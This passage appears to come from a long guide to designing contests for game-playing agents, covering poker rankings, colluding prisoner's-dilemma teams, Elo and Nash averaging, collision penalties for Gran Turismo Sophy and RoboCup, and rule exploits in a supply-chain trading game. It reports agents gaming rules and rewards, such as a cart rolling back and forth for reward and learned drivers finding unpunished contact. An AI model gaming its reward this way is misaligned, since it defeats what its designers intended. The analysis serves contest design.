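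A strong enough program can win both the total and the run-off, as Intermission did in 2017 and Slumbot did in the limit game of 2012. Slumbot played near equilibrium and may have won the total partly because there were few weak players to exploit. The Alberta group's entry for the total mixed several strategies according to how each was doing. It came fourth, and in many of its matches plain near-equilibrium play would have earned more. Michael Johanson, of the same group, showed from earlier limit contests that being nearer to equilibrium didn't guarantee success in the run-off either.

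The run-off also shows how much of a field's winnings come from one loser. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) reports the round-by-round results of a three-player contest in which four of the five entries made a profit in the first round. The fifth, dcubot, lost 62 thousandths of a big blind per game. After dcubot was eliminated, only Hyperborean still made a profit.

The drawback is that a run-off usually ends with matches between the closest rivals, which take the most hands to tell apart. In 2016 the organisers ran extra matches among the top four, and *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest* (Spice, 2016) reported that Carnegie Mellon's Baby Tartanian8 came third. Six months later Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, withdrew that result because a programming error had dealt the same sequence of cards in every extra match, leaving an effective sample of two.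 After new matches, Baby Tartanian8 came first.

### A winner that never wins a match

The iterated prisoner's dilemma allows both players to do well, unlike poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The mix of competitors therefore matters in a different way. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A typical match lasts 200 rounds, though the players don't know this.

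The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs played this game, and ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. It defects only after its opponent has, so it can never score more than its opponent in a match. If Axelrod had ranked programs by matches won, tit-for-tat would have had no wins, while a program that always defected could not have lost a match. Tit-for-tat succeeded because Axelrod counted points and because enough of the other programs cooperated.

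Tit-for-tat's rank can depend heavily on that willingness. If every entry plays every other entry once, a lone tit-for-tat among programs that always defect comes last, because it loses the opening round of each match and scores 199 to its opponent's 204. Two tit-for-tats earn 600 points each from their match with each other, and they finish ahead of the defectors as long as there are fewer than 392 defectors.

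Noise also changes the ranking. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) considers a game in which each move typically has about a 1 in 10 chance of being reversed. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. In the long run they spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 points a round, the same as two players choosing at random.

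More generous programs handle accidents better. One variant retaliates only after two defections in a row, and another ignores most defections. But an opponent that detects this generosity can defect occasionally without punishment, so the best amount of forgiveness depends on which other programs have entered.

### The team that sacrificed its members

Researchers recreated Axelrod's tournaments in 2004 and 2005, this time inviting people to submit more than one program. Rogers and colleagues at the University of Southampton entered a group of programs that worked together. The programs had no outside means of communication (University of Southampton, 2004), so they recognised one another by their opening moves.

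Each member starts a match with a fixed sequence of moves and compares its opponent's moves with the team's codes. If the opponent is the team's chosen leader, the member cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects. Two ordinary members cooperate with each other, and a member always defects against an outsider. A longer code makes mistaken recognition less likely but uses up more rounds. In the noisy game an accident can corrupt the code, so the team used error-correcting codes, which also let radio receivers recover messages through interference.

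After the opening moves, a leader scores 5 points a round against a member of its team, or about 1,000 in a match. An outsider that defects in return scores only about 200 against the same member, so each member gives the leader an advantage of about 800 points. In their experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that a team could have this effect while typically making up less than 15 per cent of the field.

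Southampton's programs took the top three places among 223 entries in the 2004 league without noise, scoring 117,057, 110,611 and 110,511 points. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, reports these scores and counts 112 entries in the Southampton group, though Slany and Kienreich aren't sure that all of them colluded. A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) puts the number at 60. The best outsider scored 100,611. If the leader did as well as that outsider in its other matches, about 21 members fully sacrificing their own scores to it could account for its lead. Both counts are much higher, so either most of the group contributed far less than it could have, or the leader did poorly against the rest of the field.

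The group also affected the order of everyone below it. The best outsider was GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects for good. That is an excellent response to a large group that defects against all outsiders. Slany and Kienreich's own program, OmegaTitForTat, periodically tried to restore cooperation and lost points each time. It finished seven points behind GRIM. (GRIM had also played 0.92 per cent more rounds on average. With that corrected, OmegaTitForTat would have been ahead.)

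Slany and Kienreich had also entered groups of programs. One group had more than 10,000 named copies of a sacrificing program, but the organisers accepted only one copy. They also submitted programs under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, apparently without the organisers noticing. In 2005 Slany and Kienreich's main group, with 20 sacrificing members, won the league without noise, and Southampton again won the noisy one.

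To prevent collusion, the organisers added a league in 2005 that allowed each team only one program, but this works only if they can tell who is behind each entry. Looking for collusion in the moves themselves is less promising. Slany and Kienreich noticed that two programs near the bottom of the one-entry league kept cooperating with the winner while it defected. They suspected collusion until they saw the same two programs do this for OmegaTitForTat, even though there was no such arrangement with that program. The winner and OmegaTitForTat probably both triggered the behaviour by accident, through moves meant to restore cooperation after it had broken down.

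Eliminating low scorers may not help either. If one team made up half of a field of 223, an ordinary member would earn about 88,000 points, mostly from cooperating with other members. A cooperative outsider would earn about the same, so the recount would not reliably remove the members first. Rogers and colleagues report that in the noisy game their approach withstood several formats proposed to counter such teams, including ones in which successful strategies multiply from one generation to the next.

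Organisers could remove the direct benefit of the sacrifice by ranking each team on the average score of its entries. When a member lets its leader exploit it, the two earn 5 points a round between them, compared with 6 if both cooperate, so the team loses points overall and gains only because the prize goes to its best entry. Under average scoring, members could still recognise and help one another, and they would still have a motive to defect against outsiders to pull them down the ranking. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* argues that any reward based on rank creates such a motive. A player that cares about its rank has a reason to lower an opponent's score by 100 points if it can do so undetected and at no loss to itself, whereas a player that cares only about its own points does not.

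### What a rating assumes

Large contests often rate entries instead of adding up their scores, because not everybody has played everybody else. The usual method is Elo, originally designed for chess. It gives each player a number R and predicts that player A will beat player B with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Agents with equal ratings are evenly matched. An agent rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points above should win 91 per cent. After each match the system raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was a surprise.

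The underlying model, Bradley-Terry, gives each player a positive strength s and sets A's chance of beating B at s_A/(s_A + s_B). With s equal to 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, this is the Elo formula. Organisers who have all the results can fit all the ratings at once by finding the strengths for which every player's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

The model makes the strong assumption that odds multiply, even for pairs that have never played. If A beats B three times in four (odds of 3 to 1), and B beats C three times in four, the model predicts that A will beat C nine times in ten (9 to 1). This fails when strategies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80 per cent of the time. No set of ratings can represent this. If every pair plays equally often, the fitted ratings are all equal and the model predicts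 50 per cent for every match.

If a copy of B enters the contest, A gains an opponent it usually beats, and C gains one it usually loses to. A's fitted rating rises to 106 points above C's, which implies that A will win 65 per cent of their matches, even though C still wins 80 per cent of them. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) illustrates a similar shift in a variant of rock-paper-scissors, where simple averaging ranks scissors first once most of the population leans towards paper.

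Elo can misrank entries even without a cycle. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) points out that it may not rank first an entry that beats every other entry head-to-head, known in voting theory as a Condorcet winner. Suppose E beats X 55 per cent of the time and W 60 per cent, while X beats W 95 per cent. If each pair plays the same number of matches, X wins the most and so gets the highest rating, even though E beats it more often than not.

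Cycles also occur in real contests. Littman and Zinkevich's *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* describes a bankroll tournament in which Teddy beat BluffBot by 0.19 small bets per hand, BluffBot beat Monash by 0.53, and Monash beat Teddy by 1.17. All three results were more than six standard deviations from zero. Hyperborean beat all three programs and won the tournament, while Monash came third with an average of −0.03. Two extra copies of Teddy would have put Monash first, with an average of 0.45 to Hyperborean's 0.40, even though Monash lost to Hyperborean by 0.72.

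### Ratings that ignore copies

Organisers can avoid the problem by publishing the full table of results without ranking anyone. Readers can then see the cycle and decide which opponents matter. But this method doesn't produce a winner, and a large field requires many matches, since n entries make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The nine entries in the 2008 limit game made 36 pairs and played 2.16 million hands. With the same number of hands per pair, a hundred entries would make 4,950 pairs and need nearly 300 million hands.

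*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) proposes Nash averaging, which reduces the table to one rating per entry and is unaffected by copies. The method finds a mixture of entries, each chosen with some probability, that no single entry beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the one with the most even probabilities. It then rates every entry by its average result against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, the mixture is a third of each, and all three tie. In the first example of this section, the mixture is E alone, so the ratings are 0 for E, −5 for X and −10 for W, however many copies of W there are.

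This robustness comes with drawbacks. The ratings ignore X's 60-point win over W because only results against E count. They can also change sharply after a small change in one result. If a rerun turned E's 5-point win over X into a 1-point loss, the mixture would switch to X alone and W's rating would drop from −10 to −60, even though W had played no differently.

Adding copies of a strategy doesn't change a ranking made by Nash averaging, but the ranking still depends on which strategies are included. *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Nash averaging partly because Elo ratings are sensitive to the population. Its benchmark mixture comes from ten trained controllers, six of them produced by the method under test, and a style of play that none of the ten uses cannot affect the result.

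Voting methods treat each game or opponent as a voter that ranks the entries from best to worst instead of scoring them, so an enormous win over one weak opponent counts as a single vote. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) gives the example of 57 Atari games as voters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) contrasts this approach with Nash averaging, which would prefer one expected win of 10 to seven wins of 1. But voting discards the size of a win, which in poker may be what an organiser wants to know. *Soft Condorcet Optimization* also warns that it's unclear how well these methods work when many results are missing, and a large contest seldom has a complete table of results.

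Under some voting rules, adding a copy of an entry cannot change the order of the others. *A continuous rating method for preferential voting. The complete case* (2009) names ranked pairs as one such rule. Ranked pairs accepts head-to-head results from most to least decisive, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. If decisiveness is measured by chips won, the rule accepts Monash's win over Teddy and BluffBot's win over Monash in the 2006 poker results, then skips Teddy's narrower win over BluffBot.

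The following table applies four rules to those results:

| Rule | Ranking with one Teddy | Ranking with three Teddys |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings | Hyperborean, BluffBot, Monash, Teddy | Monash, Hyperborean, BluffBot, Teddy |
| Run-off | Hyperborean, BluffBot, Monash, Teddy | Unchanged |
| Nash averaging | Hyperborean, BluffBot, Teddy, Monash | Unchanged |
| Ranked pairs | Hyperborean, BluffBot, Monash, Teddy | Unchanged |

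Nash averaging puts Monash last because it did worst against Hyperborean, and its huge win over Teddy doesn't count. The run-off is reliable here only because Hyperborean beat everybody. In a pure cycle of three equal entries, adding a copy of any one of them decides who wins the run-off.

For most contests, the best choice is probably the simplest ranking rule that fits the question, published with the full table of results so that others can recalculate the ranking. Total winnings suit tasks where the controller will meet many weak opponents and should profit from them, such as trading in a market. A run-off suits tasks where a strong opponent will look for the controller's weaknesses.

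### Fixed, live and hidden opponents

No ranking rule can correct for opponents missing from the field. Organisers can supply fixed opponents, let the entries play one another live, or keep some opponents hidden until the final scoring.

Fixed opponents make results comparable over time. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* replayed the winners of the three-player poker run-offs from 2009 to 2012 against one another. Their average results rose each year, from −26 thousandths of a big blind per game for the 2009 winner to −10, 11 and 24 for the winners of 2010, 2011 and 2012. Winners from different years had never met in the original contests, so the yearly rankings alone could not have shown this progress.

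Entrants can also train against published opponents. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained strategies against a collection of more than 170 others, and all of the trained strategies won standard tournaments against that collection. This is strong evidence that learning can find good responses to a large and varied field. It is weaker evidence of how those responses would do against opponents outside the collection, and the 2007 car race entry that modelled two published drivers shows how badly such a response can do against other opponents. Programs can also learn from old match records. Gibson mentions Sartre, a poker program from the University of Auckland that looked up similar situations in the logs of earlier contests and chose the action that had worked best.

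Live opponents are harder to prepare for, and they exploit any weakness they can find. But the entrants then determine the makeup of the field, including how many near-copies it contains and whether some entrants collude. Two-player matches rule out alliances like the pact in Halite, and *OpenHoldem* (2020) cites this protection against collusion as one reason researchers favour two-player poker. Near-equilibrium methods also lose their guarantee when there is a third player.

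Hidden opponents keep entrants from modelling particular rivals. The opponents have to be varied, because a hidden set in which every driver brakes early still rewards controllers that exploit early braking. Entrants also have to trust the organisers' choice of opponents until the contest ends, and each score reported during the contest reveals a little about the set.

A contest can combine all three by publishing a few opponents for development and then scoring entries against one another and against a hidden set that includes past winners. The organisers should publish the hidden opponents afterwards and replace them for the next edition. Before they announce a winner, they can recompute the ranking with each opponent left out in turn. In the 2008 no-limit game, this would have shown that Tartanian2's lead on total winnings came entirely from its matches against Ballarat.

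## Writing rules for contact and fair play

Cars on the same track and robots on the same pitch collide, and the organisers have to decide whom to penalise. A simulator can record that two cars touched, where they were and how fast each was moving, but not who caused the contact, because that depends on what each driver could reasonably expect of the other. If a car brakes early for a bend and the car behind runs into it, the data may look the same whether the leader was being careful or trying to get its rival penalised.

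The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a driver gains two seconds by getting past a rival. A clean attempt works half the time and causes accidental contact one time in ten. The driver could also push the rival aside, which always works and always causes contact. If each contact adds F seconds to the driver's time, a clean attempt gains 1 − 0.1F seconds on average and a push gains 2 − F. Pushing is best when F is below about 1.1 seconds, and a clean attempt is best when F is between about 1.1 and 10 seconds. When F is above 10 seconds, neither is worth trying and the driver stays behind.

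There may be no such range for a clumsier driver. If half of its clean attempts end in contact, a clean attempt gains 1 − 0.5F, and the gains from pushing and from a clean attempt both fall to zero at a penalty of two seconds. The driver should push if the penalty is smaller than that and never try to pass if it is larger. In this simple model, a suitable penalty exists only if clean attempts succeed more often than they cause contact. A learned controller starts out clumsy, so under a penalty that suits a skilled driver, it may learn early in training not to pass at all.

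### Who pays for a collision

Under a no-fault rule, every car involved in a collision pays the full penalty. The organisers can't blame the wrong driver, and every driver has a reason to keep its distance. But an aggressor can exploit the rule. In a race between two cars, equal penalties cancel out, so the penalty for ramming doesn't put a car at a disadvantage to its rival. In a team race, a car near the back can hit the other team's leader and make it lose far more places than the attacker does. CARLA's collision factors avoid this problem because only one entry drives at a time.

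An at-fault rule penalises only the car that caused the collision, so the organisers need a way to decide which one did. A common-sense rule is to blame the car behind. That encourages drivers to follow carefully, but it also rewards a leader for braking without warning.

A shared penalty divides a fixed amount among the cars involved, equally or by estimated blame. This reduces the harm from a wrong decision but also weakens the deterrent. If the cars share a ten-second penalty equally, a car that rams one other car loses five seconds, while a car that rams three loses only 2.5.

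Finally, the organisers can appoint human stewards to review each incident and decide who deserves a penalty. Stewards can consider context that no formula covers. Drivers then have a reason to behave in ways that look fair to those particular stewards. The main drawback is that stewards can't review the thousands of hours of practice in which a learned controller forms its habits, so its developers still need an automatic substitute during training.

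### Training Gran Turismo Sophy

Sony's researchers had to find such a substitute when they developed Gran Turismo Sophy, a learned controller for the PlayStation 4 racing game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it to race against some of the world's best players.

Sophy sets its steering and acceleration or braking ten times a second. It has an exact map of the track and receives the position, velocity and acceleration of nearby cars. One neural network selects the actions, and others estimate the range of possible future rewards as well as the average. Without estimates of the range, Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap time on one of the three tracks. To learn to drive in traffic, it trained for 7 to 12 days on about 20 PlayStations, with up to 20 cars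 on each.

The researchers adjusted the weights of the reward terms by hand. These are the terms that matter most for racing against others:

| Reward term | What Sophy gains or loses |
|---|---|
| Progress | Gains for each metre along the centre line of the track, but nothing while off course |
| Passing | Gains for each metre it makes up on a nearby opponent, and loses as much for each metre it gives up |
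| Any collision | Loses a fixed amount, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Loses more if it runs into a car ahead, in proportion to the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | Loses a further fixed amount for certain collisions that were probably its own fault |

Other penalties covered leaving the track, hitting walls and, on two of the tracks, sliding tyres.

The researchers added the passing term because an agent rewarded only for progress would stay behind a fast opponent, where it could collect large rewards without risking a crash. The term counts opponents up to 20 metres behind and 40 metres ahead. Because it is symmetrical, Sophy can't earn extra reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking. The warehouse contest in the first section had no such safeguard, and its cart rolled back and forth for reward.

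### Etiquette without a written rule

In competitive Gran Turismo, stewards decide which contact deserves a penalty. Drivers accept a small amount of accidental contact, but the rules are ambiguous, and stewards also consider what happens to the cars afterwards. The game's signal to Sophy indicated only that contact had occurred.

Wurman and colleagues first tried to assign blame automatically from the circumstances of each collision. Their attempts to model blame more accurately produced agents that the stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. They don't explain why. One plausible reason is that any automatic test of blame allows some kinds of contact that a steward would punish, and an agent that trains for thousands of hours will find them.

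For the final races, they therefore penalised every collision regardless of fault and added extra penalties for the worst kinds. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, the cars could exceed 300 kilometres an hour and collisions were especially hard to avoid. Simply raising the no-fault penalty there caused the opposite problem by making Sophy very timid.

The researchers added the unsporting-collision term for this track alone. It applied when Sophy hit another car from behind or from the side on a straight, and to any collision in a bend unless the opponent hit Sophy from behind. The final reward thus combined a no-fault collision penalty with some at-fault penalties. When the researchers removed parts of the collision penalties in later tests, the agents became noticeably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers found them much too unsportsmanlike.

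### Learning manners from opponents

Sophy's training opponents also affected how it behaved. Many game-playing programs learn by playing copies of themselves, but copies of Sophy all brake at nearly the same point. If a human brakes a fraction of a second earlier, an agent that has never raced such a driver will hit the car from behind and receive a penalty, even though the human made the slower choice. Wurman and colleagues point out that this can't happen in chess or Go, where a player's poor move never earns the opponent a penalty.

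They therefore trained Sophy against a mixture of agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers. To check how much this mattered, they trained other versions and raced them in teams of four against copies of the finished agent. A version trained only against the built-in drivers was too aggressive, while another, trained against an aggressive opponent, was less competitive. How much room an agent leaves other cars seems to depend on its training opponents as well as on the penalties.

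Some situations also came up too rarely in ordinary races for the agent to learn from them. To overtake by slipstreaming, a car has to follow another closely down a long straight, which may not happen in a given race. If every practice opponent keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. With advice from a retired Gran Turismo competitor, the researchers set up these situations using simple scripted drivers that kept to a chosen line, and mixed this practice with ordinary racing throughout the training.

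### The races of July and October 2021

Four copies of Sophy raced a team of four top Japanese players in two events in 2021, each with three races. Drivers scored 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from first place to last, and the race at Sarthe counted double.

The humans won by 86 points to 70 on 2 July, although Sophy had beaten three other leading players in solo time trials at the same event. In the rematch on 21 October, Sophy won by 104 points to 52. It won each of the first two races by 27 points to 12 and the third, at Sarthe, by 50 to 28.

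Between the two events, the researchers improved the training procedure and the mix of opponents, enlarged the network, and slightly changed the rewards and the information Sophy received. Because they changed all of these at once, the results can't show how much each change contributed. The July results do show that being faster than the best humans on an empty track was not enough to win in traffic.

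The October race at Sarthe had the most incidents. The stewards gave Sophy's team two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. This is too little evidence to say which team drove more fairly, but it shows that Sophy had not fully learned the stewards' standards. A penalty forced the car to slow to 100 kilometres an hour in certain zones, so fouls affected the result only through lost time.

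People also judged Sophy's racing etiquette before the event. Its behaviour kept changing slightly even after it had stopped improving overall, and the researchers saved thousands of versions. They first filtered these by lap time, collisions and how often the car left the track. The remaining versions took a series of skill tests, and a committee used the results and videos to pick the most competitive and best-behaved. Those then raced one another, and the best raced the game developer's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. The etiquette that the researchers couldn't write into the reward therefore came partly from this selection.

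Even so, they could not find one version that was ideal for the whole race at Sarthe. Eight cars start from a standstill there and soon reach a tight series of bends, where races against humans always began with some bumping. So Sophy used a version that started well for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The copy that started first still collided with a human in those bends and dropped to last, but went on to win the race.

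### What later work adds

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) compares automatically generated rewards with those of a version of Sony's Sophy. That version still receives both a fixed penalty for any collision and a complex one meant to reflect fault. The generated rewards generally covered the same categories as Sophy's: progress, collisions, leaving the track and passing.

Other researchers have replaced some of Sophy's exact data with images from the game. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) compares its agent with human players on lap times, which don't measure how fairly it drives. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) also measures how long its agent spends in contact with other cars. Its developers chose a saved version that spent less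 time in contact than the worst human performance they had observed, but more than the human champion.

The same paper points out that Sophy treats each opponent as a single point and has no information about which way that opponent's car is facing. The newer agent did better than Sophy in some races, probably because it judged the gaps between cars more accurately. Some contact that looks reckless may therefore come from poor information rather than from the reward.

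### Fouls in simulated football

In the RoboCup 3D simulation league, teams of humanoid robots play football. Until recently, each team had 11 players on a 30-by-20-metre pitch. The robots often fall over and land on one another, so the organisers need contact rules partly to stop the simulator from crashing.

In 2011, members of the FC Portugal team wrote a program that called fouls for crowding or pushing and removed offenders from the pitch, as they recount in *Coordination and Machine Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (2023). The league adopted it as its official referee, and others have since extended it.

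An automatic foul for charging followed in 2016. When two opponents collide, the referee program calculates how fast each was moving towards the other. A player above a set speed commits a foul and has to leave the pitch, unless it has recently touched the ball or both players were charging. The rule assigns fault by speed, so it can't catch a player that stands still in an opponent's way. RoboCup (2021) therefore let the human referee award a free kick against players that deliberately crouched with their legs spread to trip opponents.

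The crowding rule, which the 2021 rulebook calls "touching", applies when three or more players touch at once. The program moves away one player from the team with more robots in the group. This breaks up the group, but the player moved may not be the one at fault. For example, if a defender runs into two attackers who are already touching, one of the attackers has to move because they are in the majority. Until 2021, the program did not call charging in groups of three or more, so the defender would have gone unpunished. The organisers corrected this, along with faults that sometimes made the program penalise the wrong player or overlook large groups.

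### A protected pass

In 2019, the organisers added a passing mode to encourage passing and teamwork. A player within half a metre of a stationary ball could request the mode if no opponent was within a metre. Opponents then had to stay at least a metre from the ball until the player's team touched it or four seconds had passed. In return, the team couldn't score for ten seconds after the mode ended, and it had to wait three seconds before using the mode again.

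The University of Texas team, UT Austin Villa, won that year's contest. *UT Austin Villa* (MacAlpine, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team's players requested the mode only once an opponent was within 1.25 metres of the ball, because an earlier request would have wasted part of the four seconds. They did not use it when a player was ready to shoot, but they did use it near the goal to protect a player who was on the wrong side of the ball and needed time to walk round it, even if no pass followed.

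The same year, the organisers introduced a penalty for self-collisions. The simulator let a robot's limbs pass through each other, and many teams had unintentionally trained kicks that relied on this. Under the new rule, if two parts of a robot overlapped by more than four centimetres, the affected limbs froze for a second. UT Austin Villa adjusted some movements by hand and retrained others, sometimes with a stricter limit than the contest's to leave a margin for error. The team's self-collisions fell from 10.5 per game to 0.14.

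The team then played 1,000 games against each rival to measure the value of these changes. The table shows its average winning margin in goals:

| Opponent | Full team | Without passing mode | With the old self-colliding skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| magmaOffenburg | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| WrightOcean | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| HfutEngine | 4.7 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| BahiaRT | 6.4 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| FC Portugal | 7.3 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
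| ITAndroids | 9.7 | 9.4 | 6.5 |

The passing mode clearly helped against the two strongest rivals, but the small gain against BahiaRT could be due to chance. These figures show that a team had good reason to use the mode, but not how much more passing there was, because MacAlpine and colleagues measured goals. The evidence on self-collisions is more direct, since the team counted the behaviour that the organisers wanted to reduce. The self-collision rule was also easier to write, because nobody has to decide which robot is to blame.

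By 2021, the organisers had tied the passing mode more closely to passing by letting a team score before the ten seconds were up if a second player touched the ball outside the protected circle.

### When protection creates a new tactic

As a side effect, the charging foul also made it hard for opponents to stop a dribble developed by FC Portugal, in which the robot kept the ball very close. According to *Designing a skilled soccer team for RoboCup* (2023), the league responded in 2023 with a foul for holding the ball, which applied when a player kept the ball within 12 centimetres for more than five seconds with no opponent closer than 75 centimetres. RoboCup (2025) then changed the limits to prevent this kind of dribbling even when no opponent was near.

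RoboCup (2026) has moved the contest to a new simulator with seven players a side. Its rulebook keeps the fouls for charging and holding the ball but drops the passing mode and the touching rule. If an opponent is within 50 metres, a distance that covers most of the 55-metre pitch, a player may now keep the ball within 20 centimetres of itself for at most five seconds or one metre of travel.

The league also has a general fair-play rule that requires teams to follow a common-sense understanding of football. The 2026 version adds "unnatural behaviors that exploit weaknesses of the simulation" to its list of banned conduct, and the organisers can disqualify a team immediately. This broad wording covers exploits nobody has thought of yet, but a learned controller has no way to detect which of its behaviours a committee will find unnatural. Under the rulebook, teams in doubt should ask the organisers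 before the tournament. This works best if entrants watch their controllers closely enough to notice questionable behaviour.

### Testing the rules with bad drivers

Organisers who run test drivers to check their scoring formula can script three more to check the contact rules. A rammer drives into other cars, a blocker obstructs them, and an over-cautious driver brakes early and never overtakes. The following table works out on paper what would happen in four incidents if a collision carried a ten-second penalty:

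| Incident | No-fault | Car behind at fault | Shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rammer hits an ordinary car from behind | Both lose 10 s | Rammer loses 10 s | Both lose 5 s |
| Rammer pushes an ordinary car off from alongside | Both lose 10 s | Nobody loses time | Both lose 5 s |
| Blocker brakes on a straight and an ordinary car hits it | Both lose 10 s | Ordinary car loses 10 s | Both lose 5 s |
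| Over-cautious driver brakes early for a bend and an ordinary car hits it | Both lose 10 s | Ordinary car loses 10 s | Both lose 5 s |

None of these rules distinguishes the blocker from the over-cautious driver. The organisers could tell them apart by first running each car alone and recording where it brakes. The over-cautious driver brakes early even on an empty track, while the blocker brakes early only when another car is behind it.

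Organisers can also investigate a collision by rerunning it in the simulator, which stewards in a real race can't do. They rewind to a few seconds before the collision, replace one car's driver with a standard one and run the scene again, then do the same for the other car. If only one of the replacements prevents the collision, the driver it replaced probably caused it. The result depends on how the standard driver behaves, so the organisers should publish that driver with the rules.

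After these checks, the organisers should run full races with ordinary entries, then repeat them with each bad driver in turn replacing one of those entries. For every car, they should record its finishing position, its penalties and the penalties other cars received after touching it. The rammer and the blocker should finish lower than the ordinary entry they replaced, and the cars they hit or block should not receive many more penalties than before. The over-cautious driver should receive few penalties but still finish lower than the entry it replaced. If it finishes higher, the penalties are probably too harsh. Some races should include contact between three or more cars, since several of the RoboCup referee program's mistakes involved groups of players.

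People should also judge a sample of the collisions without seeing the program's decisions. A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If the program agrees with them in 95 cases out of 100, but the other five are all sideways pushes that it failed to punish, entrants' controllers could learn to push sideways.

Scripted drivers reveal only the loopholes someone has already thought of. To look for others, the organisers can train a controller on the contest score alone, with no added collision penalty, and watch how it wins.

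## Changing the rules when one strategy takes over

Even well-tested rules can have a weakness that shows up only once people start competing. One entrant finds a strategy that beats everything else, others copy it, and soon the contest measures little besides who uses it best. The organisers then have to confirm that this has happened, decide whether the strategy is an exploit or just good play, predict what a rule change would do, announce the change, and keep scores from the old and new rules apart.

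Between 2003 and 2005, the organisers of the supply-chain contest in the Trading Agent Competition changed the rules to stop one strategy from dominating. Their first attempt failed, and researchers later simulated thousands of games to find out why.

### A rush for parts on the first day

Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) describe the game in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*. Six agents each run a company that makes PCs. Over 220 simulated days, they buy components from eight suppliers, assemble 16 models and compete for customers, with 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. The agent with the most money at the end wins, and leftover stock is worthless. The organisers wanted to encourage agents that manage risk and adapt to changing conditions.

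In the first contest, in 2003, the suppliers' pricing formula worked against this aim. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, explain that a supplier charged

base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / total capacity),

counting capacity from the day of the order to the delivery date. At the start of the game, which the entrants called day 0, all capacity was free and every component cost half its base price. It could never be cheaper later, and as a supplier's order book filled up, the price rose towards the full base price.

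Each customer had a maximum price between 0.75 and 1.25 times the combined base price of the PC's parts. An agent that bought parts at half price could therefore charge even the customers with the lowest limits 1.5 times what the parts had cost. If an agent paid full price, only about half of the customers would pay enough to cover its costs. Waiting also became less attractive as rivals ordered more, because their orders used up capacity and raised prices for everyone else.

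This became a problem when most agents did it, because they committed themselves before they knew how many PCs customers would want. Average demand could start anywhere from 80 to 320 requests a day. When it stayed low, agents with large stocks of parts kept cutting their prices, since any sale was better than none.

TacTex, from the University of Texas, was the first to order aggressively, asking each supplier for 8,000 of each component in its first qualifying game. Nobody discussed the strategy on the contest's message boards, perhaps because entrants didn't want to draw attention to it. By the last preliminary round, most agents were using it.

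### A blocking order that helped the whole field

Estelle and his colleagues had entered Deep Maize, an agent from the University of Michigan designed to respond to demand during the game. This design was of little use if all the agents bought their parts on day 0, so for the second semi-final they modified Deep Maize to block the other agents' orders.

Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component by day 30. That was 170 days' worth of production, so the supplier could offer only part of it by then, or all of it much later. The supplier reserved capacity for both offers until Deep Maize answered, so agents whose requests it handled afterwards got no useful offers that day. Deep Maize then accepted the partial delivery, at most 14,000 units, and turned down the rest. The organisers had foreseen this trick and made suppliers give lower priority to agents that refused offers,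 but priority mattered less after day 0.

During the semi-final, someone complained in the chat room about being unable to get hard disks. In that heat, which included Deep Maize, the agents together ordered an average of 27,377 units of each component from each supplier on day 0, and made an average profit of $7.02 million. In the heat without Deep Maize, the agents there ordered 70,744 units and lost an average of $17.51 million.

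The two heats had different agents and different demand, so this comparison alone can't show that blocking raised profits. Estelle and colleagues therefore ran controlled games between versions of their own agent. Without a blocker, each additional agent that ordered aggressively lowered the six agents' combined profit by about $20.9 million, but with a blocker, the number of aggressive agents made no significant difference.

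In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by switching strategies on its own. Without a blocker, the only equilibrium with fixed strategies had four agents ordering aggressively and two ordering normally. Aggressive ordering was therefore not always the best choice, but it was attractive enough to ruin the game. In the equilibrium where agents chose between the two strategies at random, each lost an expected $9.59 million. With a blocker, each made an expected profit of $5.92 million or $7.01 million, depending on the equilibrium.

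### The storage charge of 2004

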